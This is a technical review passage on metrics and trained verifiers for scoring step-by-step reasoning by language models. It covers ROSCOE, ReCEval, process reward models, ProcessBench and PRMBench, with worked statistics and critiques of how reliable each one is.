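The semantic alignment scores check whether the steps resemble the problem. An embedding model converts each sentence of the problem and each step of the solution into a vector. If the problem has sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the alignment of step *h*ᵢ is

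alignment(*h*ᵢ) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)] / 2.

This takes the sentence most similar to the step and rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1. Faithfulness-Step is the mean alignment over all *N* steps:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/*N*) Σ alignment(*h*ᵢ).

In ROSCOE, "faithfulness" means that the steps agree with the text of the problem, not that they reflect the computation behind the answer. A related score, Info-Step, also measures whether each sentence of the problem resembles some step.

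The semantic similarity scores compare larger pieces of text or detect repeated steps. Info-Chain compares the whole solution with the whole problem. Repetition-Step finds the two most similar steps and calculates (1 − their cosine similarity)/2, so a solution that includes the same step twice scores 0.

The logical inference scores use a natural language inference model, which reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Self-Consistency is

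1 − max *p*(*h*ᵢ contradicts *h*ⱼ),

where the maximum is over all pairs of steps. If a solution mentions 96 cookies in one step and 72 in another, the inference model might put the probability of a contradiction at 0.9, and Self-Consistency would be 0.1. Source-Consistency does the same for each step and each sentence of the problem. Both scores use the loose definition of validity, which only rules out contradictions.

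The language coherence scores measure fluency. Two are based on how well GPT-2, an early language model, predicts the text, and the third is a classifier's estimate of whether each step is grammatical.

### Why embeddings barely notice arithmetic errors

Suppose a problem reads "Sam has 5 marbles. He finds 7 more. How many marbles does he have now?" One solution contains the step "5 + 7 = 12" and another contains "5 + 7 = 13". The similarities in this table are made up for illustration.

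| Step | Cosine with sentence 1 | Cosine with sentence 2 | Cosine with sentence 3 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 12 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.810 |
| 5 + 7 = 13 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.805 |

The two steps differ in one number, and an embedding model mostly captures what a text is about, so their vectors are almost the same. The problem doesn't contain 12 or 13, so the correct result has no better match in it than the wrong one. In a four-step solution where the other three steps stay the same, the error would lower Faithfulness-Step by about 0.001. Golovneva and colleagues report that their embedding-based scores varied by about 0.01 unless they fixed the random seed.

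A useful step usually adds something that the problem doesn't state, so high alignment isn't necessarily a good sign. The surest way to score well is to copy the problem. When GPT-3 answered one reading-comprehension question by copying out much of the passage, its response scored 0.966 on Info-Step, although the annotators had marked it as redundant.

### Somers' D

To test their scores, Golovneva and colleagues compared them with labels showing which solutions contained a given error. They measured the agreement with Somers' *D*, defined as

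*D* = τ(*X*, *Y*) / τ(*X*, *X*),

where *X* is the label, *Y* is the score and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. With a yes/no label, the division leaves only the pairs that consist of one sound and one faulty solution. *D* is then the share of these pairs in which the sound solution scores higher, minus the share in which the faulty one does.

AUROC uses the same pairs but counts a tie as half a success. If *u* is the share of pairs in the right order, *v* the share in the wrong order and *w* the share of ties, AUROC is *u* + *w*/2. Since *u* + *v* + *w* = 1,

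2 × AUROC − 1 = 2*u* + *w* − 1 = *u* − *v* = *D*.

For example, six sound and four faulty solutions make 24 pairs. If a score orders 18 of them correctly, orders 4 wrongly and ties on 2, *D* is 14/24, or 0.58, and AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. A *D* of 0 corresponds to guessing.

### Artificially damaged solutions

The ROSCOE paper first tested the scores on artificial errors. It took correct solutions from six datasets and altered half of them according to 12 rules, such as repeating, deleting or negating a step, or replacing a number at random. For each dataset, the table shows the highest correlation, which is the figure given in the paper's main results, and the type of error that produced it.

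| Dataset | Content | Highest *D* | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC | Commonsense explanations | 1.000 | Repeated step |
| AQUA | Algebra word problems | 0.991 | Repeated step |
| EntailmentBank | School science | 0.955 | Negated step |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.949 | Repeated step |
| ASDIV | Arithmetic word problems | 0.879 | Shuffled operations |
| ProofWriter | Logic puzzles | 0.788 | Grammar error |

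Three of the four results above 0.9 are for detecting a step repeated word for word. A program could do this by comparing the sentences as strings, without any embeddings.

Detailed results for MATH show how the scores performed on other kinds of damage. The researchers tested two ready-made embedding models and one they had tuned themselves.

| Damage to MATH solutions | Faithfulness-Step, ready-made embeddings | Faithfulness-Step, tuned embeddings | Info-Chain, tuned embeddings |
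|---|---|---|---|
| One number replaced | 0.060 and 0.073 | 0.376 | 0.698 |
| One operation replaced | 0.048 and 0.033 | 0.415 | 0.757 |
| One step negated | 0.025 and 0.142 | 0.614 | 0.777 |
| One step deleted | 0.070 and 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.216 |

With the ready-made embeddings, Faithfulness-Step had an AUROC of only 0.53 or 0.54 for detecting a replaced number, which is consistent with the marble example. Tuning the embeddings helped a great deal, and Info-Chain then reached an AUROC of 0.85. Deleted steps remained hard to detect because a missing step leaves no text to compare.

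However, the researchers had tuned the model on the training sections of the same datasets, damaged by the same rules. The tuning moved the vector of an intact solution closer to the vector of its problem and moved the vector of a damaged solution further away. The tuned scores therefore show how well the model recognizes kinds of damage it was trained on, and are only weak evidence that it can recognize the mistakes language models make.

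The scores also aren't comparable across datasets. Golovneva and colleagues looked for thresholds that would separate damaged solutions from intact ones. They could usually find one for a single dataset, but it failed on others. An Info-Chain threshold of about 0.95 detected repeated steps in EntailmentBank but would have flagged almost every solution in EQASC, including the intact ones. Using the scores on a new kind of problem therefore requires labelled examples to choose a threshold.

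### Errors that people found in GSM8K solutions

For a harder test with real mistakes, the five experts labelled 200 GSM8K solutions written by a 175-billion-parameter model, along with solutions from four other datasets. The best correlation on GSM8K was 0.638, an AUROC of about 0.82. The table breaks down the GSM8K results by type of error, leaving out grammar and repetition because only four solutions had grammar errors and only two had repetition. The last three columns are for whichever score did best without a reference solution.

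| Error | Solutions with the error | *D* of Faithfulness-Step, tuned embeddings | Best score | Its *D* | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.027 | Repetition-Step | 0.354 | 0.68 |
| Commonsense | 58 | 0.097 | Repetition-Step | 0.275 | 0.64 |
| Coherency | 57 | −0.024 | Self-Consistency | 0.219 | 0.61 |
| Factuality | 56 | 0.014 | Self-Consistency | 0.345 | 0.67 |
| Redundancy | 13 | −0.019 | Repetition-Step | 0.638 | 0.82 |
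| Hallucination | 8 | −0.138 | Repetition-Token | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | −0.101 | Repetition-Step | 0.563 | 0.78 |

The correlation of 0.638 is for redundancy, which only 13 solutions had, so the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.07. It is also the best of many results, since the detailed figures for GSM8K contain 253 correlations, from 23 versions of the scores and 11 human judgements. Picking the highest favours lucky results, as it does when a developer reports the best of several models. For the four common errors, the best AUROC is between 0.61 and 0.68, even after the same kind of selection.

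Faithfulness-Step did no better than guessing at detecting any of the common errors, including factuality errors, which it should be well suited to detect. In one problem, Rory orders two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, and pays a delivery fee and a tip. The model counted only one of each item, so it reached $17 instead of $29. The solution still scored 0.801 for faithfulness, near the highest of any solution, because its wording stayed close to the problem's.

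The advantage from tuning didn't carry over either. Info-Chain had a *D* of 0.698 for artificially replaced numbers in MATH but 0.121 for real arithmetic errors in GSM8K. There were only seven of these real errors, so the second figure is very uncertain. Its *D* for the more common factuality errors was 0.080.

Oddly, repetition scores were the best at detecting five of the seven types of error, including arithmetic mistakes. They may partly be measuring length. Repetition-Step uses the most similar pair of steps, and a longer solution has more pairs, so its most similar pair tends to be more alike. A longer solution also has more room for errors. When Golovneva and colleagues deleted a step from the short explanations in EQASC, *D* was −1.000, so every damaged explanation got a better repetition score than every intact one.

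The results for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, fit this explanation. The highest correlation was 0.824, again between Repetition-Step and redundancy. Prasad and colleagues note that fewer than 20% of the DROP solutions have more than one step. A one-step solution has no pairs of steps to compare, so the score may have mostly separated one-step solutions from longer ones.

Perplexity-Chain, one of the fluency scores, had an even stronger correlation with redundancy in GSM8K (−0.682), but in the wrong direction. Solutions that were more predictable to GPT-2 were more likely to be redundant. Reversing this score would have given an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the best result in the table. Length could be part of the reason here too, because text usually becomes easier to predict when more text precedes it.

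### With a reference solution

All these results are for scores that don't use a reference solution. When Golovneva and colleagues compared the GSM8K solutions with correct ones written by people, the best correlation for missing steps rose from 0.354 to 0.896, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. Having a reference mattered more than the choice of metric, since even ROUGE-L, an older measure of word overlap, reached 0.730.

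A reference solution contains the correct answer, so some of this improvement may come from detecting that the final answers differ, which would add little to ordinary answer accuracy. A problem may also have several good solutions, and a comparison with only one of them can penalize the others.

### ReCEval

Prasad and colleagues also aim to score steps without a reference, but they define a good step differently. They treat a solution as an informal proof in which every step should be correct and bring the reader closer to the answer.

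To judge correctness, a program splits each step into premises and a conclusion. In one GSM8K step, for example, the premise is that some boots cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined, and the conclusion is that the boots cost $104. An inference model then estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. This is stricter than Self-Consistency, because a conclusion that the premises neither support nor contradict gets a low score. Another score measures whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or any earlier conclusion.

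To judge whether a step is informative, Prasad and colleagues measure how much easier it makes the answer to predict. A language model *g* estimates the probability of the final answer *a* from the steps so far. The information gain of step *s*ᵢ is

gain(*s*ᵢ) = log *g*(*a* | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ) − log *g*(*a* | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁).

If a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.5, its gain is log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 using natural logarithms. Repeating the step would leave the probability at about 0.5, so the repeated step's gain would be about 0.

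This quantity is a form of conditional 𝒱-information. In ordinary information theory, a step that follows from the problem adds no information, because the problem already determines the answer. 𝒱-information counts only the information that a limited family of models, 𝒱, can use, so a step can be informative by giving the result of work that the model would otherwise have to do. Prasad and colleagues used T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on correct solutions.

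The formula looks like the definition of step utility as *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁, but it uses the solution's own answer, which may be wrong. A step that leads convincingly to a wrong answer therefore has a high gain.

Another problem arises on GSM8K, where the text that *g* has to predict is the question followed by the answer. The formula uses the average log-probability per token, so most of the average comes from the question. If the question has 48 tokens and the answer has 2, a rise of 0.92 in the average for the answer tokens raises the overall average by only about 0.04.

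ReCEval scores a solution by its worst step, because one bad step can ruin a proof. This rule is too strict for information gain. Only 72.7% of the correct, human-written solutions in EntailmentBank had a positive gain at every step, so more than a quarter contained at least one step that seemed to make the answer harder to predict. Solutions with an added useless step had a positive gain at every step 35% to 39% of the time.

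### Comparing ReCEval with ROSCOE

Prasad and colleagues also found a shortcut for detecting the errors that ROSCOE's developers had inserted into solutions. For example, one EntailmentBank problem states that Earth is a kind of planet and that moons orbit planets. The developers changed a fact copied from the problem, so that the solution contained "earth is not a planet". A score can detect this error by comparing the sentence with the problem, without following the argument. Prasad and colleagues instead changed the conclusion to "so moon does not orbit earth". The problem doesn't state this conclusion or its opposite.

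One of the ROSCOE scores was 0.86 for the intact solution. It fell to 0.24 after the original damage but only to 0.67 after the new damage. The ReCEval score fell from 0.91 to 0.21 after the original damage and to 0.25 after the new damage. The table shows the correlations for the whole test set, with the best score from each suite.

| Damage | ROSCOE | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion replaced by an unrelated statement | 0.62 | 0.89 |
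| Conclusion negated | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Conclusions swapped | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Step repeated word for word | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Step repeated in other words | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Checking whether the premises entail the conclusion clearly helped detect unrelated statements, raising AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.95. But these were artificial errors in science explanations, where an inference model can often judge a step from its wording.

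The improvement was much smaller on the human-labelled GSM8K solutions. ReCEval's best correlation with overall quality was 0.36, compared with 0.28 for ROSCOE. For logical errors, ReCEval scored 0.25 and ROSCOE 0.22. ReCEval's score is equivalent to an AUROC of only about 0.63. ReCEval did worse than ROSCOE on arithmetic errors (0.32 compared with 0.44), and Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator for these.

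Even these gains depend on which version of ROSCOE is the baseline. Prasad and colleagues used the tuned embeddings, but one of the ready-made models had done better on GSM8K in the original experiments. With that model, Repetition-Step had a correlation of 0.322 with overall quality and 0.638 with redundancy. Compared with these results, ReCEval's lead on quality shrinks to 0.04, and its correlation of 0.55 with redundancy is lower.

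Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the scores could help a model find correct answers. They had FLAN T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, write 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem and picked the one with the best scores. Accuracy was 20.5% with ReCEval and at most 19.0% with ROSCOE, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote a single solution by always choosing the most likely next token. On a test of about 1,000 problems, the standard error of each figure is more than 1 percentage point, so the experiment doesn't show which suite is better. They didn't compare either suite with choosing the most common of the 20 answers, which needs no step scores.

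### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

Researchers still use inference models to score reasoning. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, tested seven models on four benchmarks and measured six properties, including accuracy, consistency between runs and "local logical coherence". To measure local logical coherence, they used an inference model to check whether each sentence of the reasoning contradicts the next.

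Across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this coherence score had no significant correlation with accuracy or any of the other properties. Şenol and colleagues interpret this to mean the score measures a separate aspect of reasoning. But a score that was mostly noise would also be uncorrelated with everything else. With 28 data points, only correlations of about 0.37 or more are significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest one.

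Agreement with human judgements would be better evidence, but the reported agreement isn't strong. Şenol and colleagues cite work by Becerra-Monsalve and colleagues, who found correlations of at most 0.453 between human ratings and scores based on inference models.

Comparing only neighbouring sentences also misses contradictions between distant steps. When Prasad and colleagues limited their contradiction check to the previous step, its correlation with negated conclusions fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Lee and Hockenmaier raise the more general concern that an evaluator that can detect whether a step agrees with the problem may still be poor at detecting whether it follows from earlier steps. ROSCOE uses the same inference model for both.

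### Long reasoning traces

ROSCOE and ReCEval date from a time when a typical solution had a few sentences. Current reasoning models can write hundreds before they answer, which makes scores based on the worst pair of steps less reliable. A solution with 5 steps has 10 pairs, while one with 200 steps has 19,900. If the inference model wrongly reported a contradiction for one pair in 1,000, independently of the other pairs, such a score would wrongly flag about 1% of sound solutions with 5 steps and practically all of those with 200.

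Many of the contradictions in a long trace are also real but harmless. A reasoning model may try an approach, find a mistake and correct it. The corrected step contradicts the earlier one, so Self-Consistency gives the trace a low score even though the correction improved it.

Averaged scores have the opposite problem, because one fatal error in a trace of 200 steps accounts for only 1/200 of Faithfulness-Step. Scores that embed the whole solution are also limited by length, because ROSCOE's embedding model was tuned on texts of at most 512 tokens.

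Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, developed a score for the traces of reasoning models that looks at the role of each sentence in an argument. A small classifier assigns each sentence one or more of eight labels, such as claim, evidence, rebuttal or monitoring (the model commenting on its own progress). The labels draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument and on psychological research about how people monitor their own thinking. The final score is

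TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence.

State validity measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of acceptable combinations. Transition coherence depends on the order of the labels. For example, going from evidence to a claim counts as good, and going from monitoring to a hedge counts as bad.

The classifier makes many mistakes. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, was 0.666 on 400 sentences labelled by people. The task is hard for people too, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.672).

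Kim and Yang tested seven models on 39 benchmarks, using about 26,300 traces, and found a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE and accuracy. The correlation may largely reflect differences in difficulty between the benchmarks. Hard questions lower accuracy, and they probably also lower the TRACE score because models hedge and backtrack more on them. Within a single benchmark, a less accurate model can score higher. On the AIME questions from 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek R1 had an average accuracy of 92% and a TRACE score of 0.581, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B had an accuracy of 65% and a TRACE score of 0.623.

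TRACE also isn't designed to check whether a sentence is true. "Sam has 5 marbles and finds 7 more, so he has 13" has the same structure as the correct version ending in 12: evidence followed by a claim. Telling them apart requires something that can do the addition, such as a calculator, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's work) or a process reward model trained to score each step.

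## Judging steps with trained verifiers and language models

A judge model needs only a prompt telling it to look for mistakes, whereas a process reward model, also called a verifier, needs training on solutions with a label for every step. The meaning of a verifier's score depends largely on where those labels came from.

### Human step labels

To build the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable. The neutral label is for unclear cases, such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labeling stops at the first mistake, because one mistake is enough to make a solution faulty. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that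 their best verifier at the time rated highly, because each contained at least one mistake the verifier had missed.

The verifier reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts the label. In the common version with two labels, training minimizes

−Σ [*y*ᵢ log *r*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *r*ᵢ)],

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and *r*ᵢ is the predicted probability that step *i* is good. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities. Three steps with 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give 0.38. When their verifier picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, 78.2% of the picks on the 500 held-out MATH problems had the correct answer. That was better than taking the most common answer or using a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct.

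### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after step *t*.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", write eight continuations from there to a final answer.
3. Compare the eight answers with the answer key.
4. Label the step with the share of correct answers (the soft label), or with 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise (the hard label).

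If six of the eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The researchers trained on the hard labels because these work with ordinary language-model software.

The soft label estimates *V*ₜ, the probability of reaching the correct answer from step *t*. It therefore measures utility, and an invalid step can get a good label. Suppose a solution to the problem about Beth's cookies begins with "4 × 24 = 86 cookies". Of eight continuations, six redo the multiplication, get 96 and correctly answer 6. The other two divide 86 by 16 and get the wrong answer. The false step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, so the verifier learns to approve it.

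Valid steps can be mislabeled too. If the completer has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem from a valid step, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the step will get a hard label of 0. An invalid step from which the completer recovers 10% of the time will get a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states an assumption that would make such labels accurate. It defines step correctness so that a solution containing an incorrect step never reaches the right answer. Under this definition, every step in a solution that reaches the right answer counts as correct, even a false one such as 4 × 24 = 86.

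The labels are still useful for choosing between answers. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its verifier, given 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, picked a correct one for 93.3% of GSM8K problems and 47.0% of MATH-500 problems. Taking the most common answer gave 88.2% and 45.4%.

### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an evaluator can find mistakes in a solution. The evaluator gets a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must name the first step that contains an error or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because it is debatable whether they are correct. For example, if a solution wrongly states that 4 × 24 = 86, the later step "86 ÷ 16 = 5.375" is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

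The test has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions.

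Let *E* be the share of faulty solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the right step, and *C* the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*).

An evaluator that marks every solution correct has *E* = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0. A verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K had *E* = 48.0% and *C* = 90.1% on the MATH problems, for an F1 of 62.6. The table shows F1 for this verifier and some others from the original tests.

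| Evaluator | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Judge | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | Verifier, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Verifier | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
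| Math-Shepherd-7B | Verifier, sampled labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The best judges did much better than the verifiers. One reason is that a judge can reason at length before it answers, while these verifiers score each step immediately. But the judges at the top of the table are also much more capable models. At equal size, training helped a lot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored only 19.9 as a prompted judge, but 56.5 after it was trained as a verifier on PRM800K. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that training without any step labels still gave a gain of 8 to 14 points over a prompted judge.

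Zheng and colleagues also counted how often a solution with the correct final answer contained an error. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500 solutions) for Omni-MATH. A correct answer on Omni-MATH was therefore very weak evidence that the solution was sound.

The 51.8% figure does not apply to the leading models of 2026. The solutions came from open models of 2024, some with only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers balanced the sample to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating it. The labels for hard problems are also less certain. The first three annotators all agreed on 66.7% of the faulty GSM8K solutions in the test, but on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The rise with difficulty is harder to dismiss, because it appeared for every model that wrote solutions.

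### Which labels teach a verifier to find errors

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter verifiers to compare three sources of labels. They tested each verifier on ProcessBench and on picking the best of eight solutions to problems from seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Accuracy of the picks | ProcessBench F1 |
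|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three verifiers rank in the opposite order on the two tests. However, their picks differ only slightly in accuracy, and none of the verifiers beat choosing the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. The verifier trained on sampled continuations passed only 41.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the one trained on human labels. Such a low pass rate would be expected if the completer often failed to finish hard problems from valid steps.

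The comparison between judge labels and sampled labels is the fairest, because both cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from the solutions. Sampling also did best on GSM8K, where the completer rarely fails.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the sampled continuations placed the first error at the same step. About 40% remained, and a verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also noticed that many existing verifiers gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer. Such a verifier mostly checks answers, which is enough to choose among eight solutions but not to locate an error in the middle of one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes from its own ProcessBench results that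 human step annotations are still particularly important for locating errors.

### PRMBench

ProcessBench doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, but *PRMBench* does. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert specific faults into correct PRM800K solutions, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. Eight of the nine categories contain these faults. The ninth contains different correct solutions to the same problem, which an evaluator should not mark as wrong. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and accepted more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable.

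The score is a weighted combination of two ordinary F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognizing sound ones. Random labels score 50, and people scored 83.8. The best models in the original tests, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, both scored 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only a sample of 394 cases.

Many verifiers approved almost every step. One labelled 95.0% of the sound steps correctly but only 13.0% of the faulty ones. Redundancy was especially hard to detect, and the dedicated verifiers averaged 50.5 on it, no better than random labels. This is partly because a redundant step can still be valid, and training a verifier to judge validity doesn't teach it to flag redundancy.

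The faults in PRMBench are artificial, like those that ROSCOE's developers inserted, so the benchmark may not predict how well an evaluator finds the mistakes that models naturally make. Across seven verifiers, Song and colleagues found almost no association between PRMBench score and accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions (Somers' *D* = −0.05). With so few verifiers, and average accuracies ranging only from 72.7% to 75.1%, chance could easily hide a real relationship. The results do show that a verifier can be good at picking solutions and bad at judging steps. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than random labels, but picked solutions slightly better than a verifier that scored 65.5.

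### Recent scores

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports some of the newest results for trained verifiers. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. The model writes an analysis of each step before judging it, using its earlier verdicts and the steps that follow as context. The paper claims gains of 5.4 and 7.8 points over strong baselines, but its own results include GenPRM, an older 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, 1.5 points below the new model.

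The 2024 model o1-mini, prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, 12 points more than GPRM. The comparison in *GPRM* includes no leading model from 2026, but such models probably score higher still, given how much better they now are at mathematics. Evaluators do less well outside mathematics. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks, GPRM found the earliest faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1.

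### Whether one evaluator works for several criteria

Researchers often use one evaluator to judge several criteria. Lee and Hockenmaier examined whether this works, using published results from tests that compare evaluators' judgments with labelled errors.

| Pair of criteria | Evidence | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and groundedness | REVEAL, a set of labelled answers to commonsense questions | Weak correlation |
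| Validity and coherence | Two PRMBench categories, contradictions and missing conditions | High correlation |
| Validity and utility | ProcessBench and the accuracy of picks from several solutions | Correlated (*R*² = 0.69), but less closely |

On REVEAL, an inference model like the one ROSCOE uses judged groundedness well but scored more than 10 points below the judge models on validity.

The correlation between validity and coherence is weaker evidence of transfer. A more capable model tends to do better at everything, so two unrelated skills can be correlated across models of very different ability. Qwen2.5-Math-72B is also a clear exception in the same PRMBench results, with the second-highest score for detecting contradictions (71.6) but a score for missing conditions (47.4) below the level of random labels.

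Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' comparison of label sources is better evidence about validity and utility, because all their verifiers started from the same model. The verifier trained on sampled continuations was worst at finding errors, and filtering with a judge's labels helped. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that validity and utility complement each other. An evaluator therefore needs a separate test for each criterion it will be used to judge.

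### Filtered Reasoning Score

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare models instead of individual solutions. Each model writes 16 reasoning traces per problem. A trace's confidence is the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. The researchers pool the traces from the whole benchmark, keep the most confident 10% and have GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of them from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" here means the trace is consistent and has no hidden shortcuts, not that it reflects the model's computation. The score is the average of the four grades, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

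To validate the judge, ten people graded 500 traces. Over the resulting 2,000 pairs of judge and human grades, the Spearman correlation was 0.73, and 78% of the pairs were within one point. If both had picked grades at random, 52% of the pairs would have been that close. The traces came from nine models and six benchmarks of very different quality, which makes a high overall correlation easier to reach than a high correlation within a single model. Only one person graded each trace, so how well two people would have agreed is unknown.

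Three of the four grades, faithfulness, coherence and utility, are nearly duplicates. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, their correlations with each other were 0.90 to 0.98, and ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four. Only factuality added much separate information. The correlations don't show whether the three qualities go together in these traces or the judge's grades for all three reflect one overall assessment.

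Under the new score, Qwen2.5-7B fell from first place by ordinary accuracy to seventh, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B rose from eighth to second. But much of this change comes from selecting confident traces, not from grading their steps. Qwen2.5-7B was already sixth and the DeepSeek model third when ranked by accuracy on the most confident 10% of traces. The judge also saw the correct answer, so it could mark down a trace just because its answer was wrong.

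Phi-4-Reasoning is a better example of what the grades add. Its confident traces were the most accurate of any model's, at 79.3%, but its score was only 69.7. In many of these traces, the model solved the problem and then repeated itself at length, which raised its confidence and lowered the quality of the text.

Pathak and colleagues also compared their judge with a process reward model. The correlation between the two was only 0.15 across all traces, but 0.78 across the confident ones. Two reasonable ways of grading reasoning can therefore agree only weakly overall, so a result based on one may not hold for the other.

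### False alarms in long traces

The solutions in ProcessBench have five to nine steps on average. In longer traces, rare false alarms add up. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. The probability that a trace with 50 sound steps raises no false alarm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, so the judge rejects about 64% of such traces. The table shows the share of completely sound traces that it would reject at different error rates.

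| Steps in the trace | 2% of sound steps flagged | 0.5% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% | 18% |

An error rate of 2% per step is realistic. The largest GPRM model passed 78.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps, so it raised a false alarm on about 3.3% of steps. For o1-mini, which passed 91.7%, the rate is about 1.2%. If these rates held for 50-step traces, GPRM would reject 81% of the sound ones and o1-mini 44%.

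A judge's errors on different steps are not independent, which usually means it rejects fewer sound traces. A judge that misunderstands a problem may flag many steps of the same trace. In the extreme case, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of steps would flag every step in 2% of sound traces and none in the others, so it would reject only 2% of sound traces. Taking the majority verdict of three judges would also help. If each wrongly flagged 2% of steps independently, the majority would wrongly flag only 0.12%, and about 6% of sound 50-step traces would be rejected. But three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority can outvote the one judge that found a real error.

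Multiplying step scores causes a similar problem. Fifty steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.36, which is lower than the 0.5 for a two-step solution with scores of 1 and 0.5. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this decline, but a longer trace is still more likely to contain an unfairly low score.

### Where one step ends

These calculations depend on where each step in a trace begins and ends. Models often separate steps with blank lines, but some put a whole argument in one paragraph and others start a new paragraph for every equation. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model accidentally changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions. Smaller steps make an error easier to locate. They also lower the share of faulty steps, since one error in 5 steps is 20% and the same error in 20 steps is 5%.

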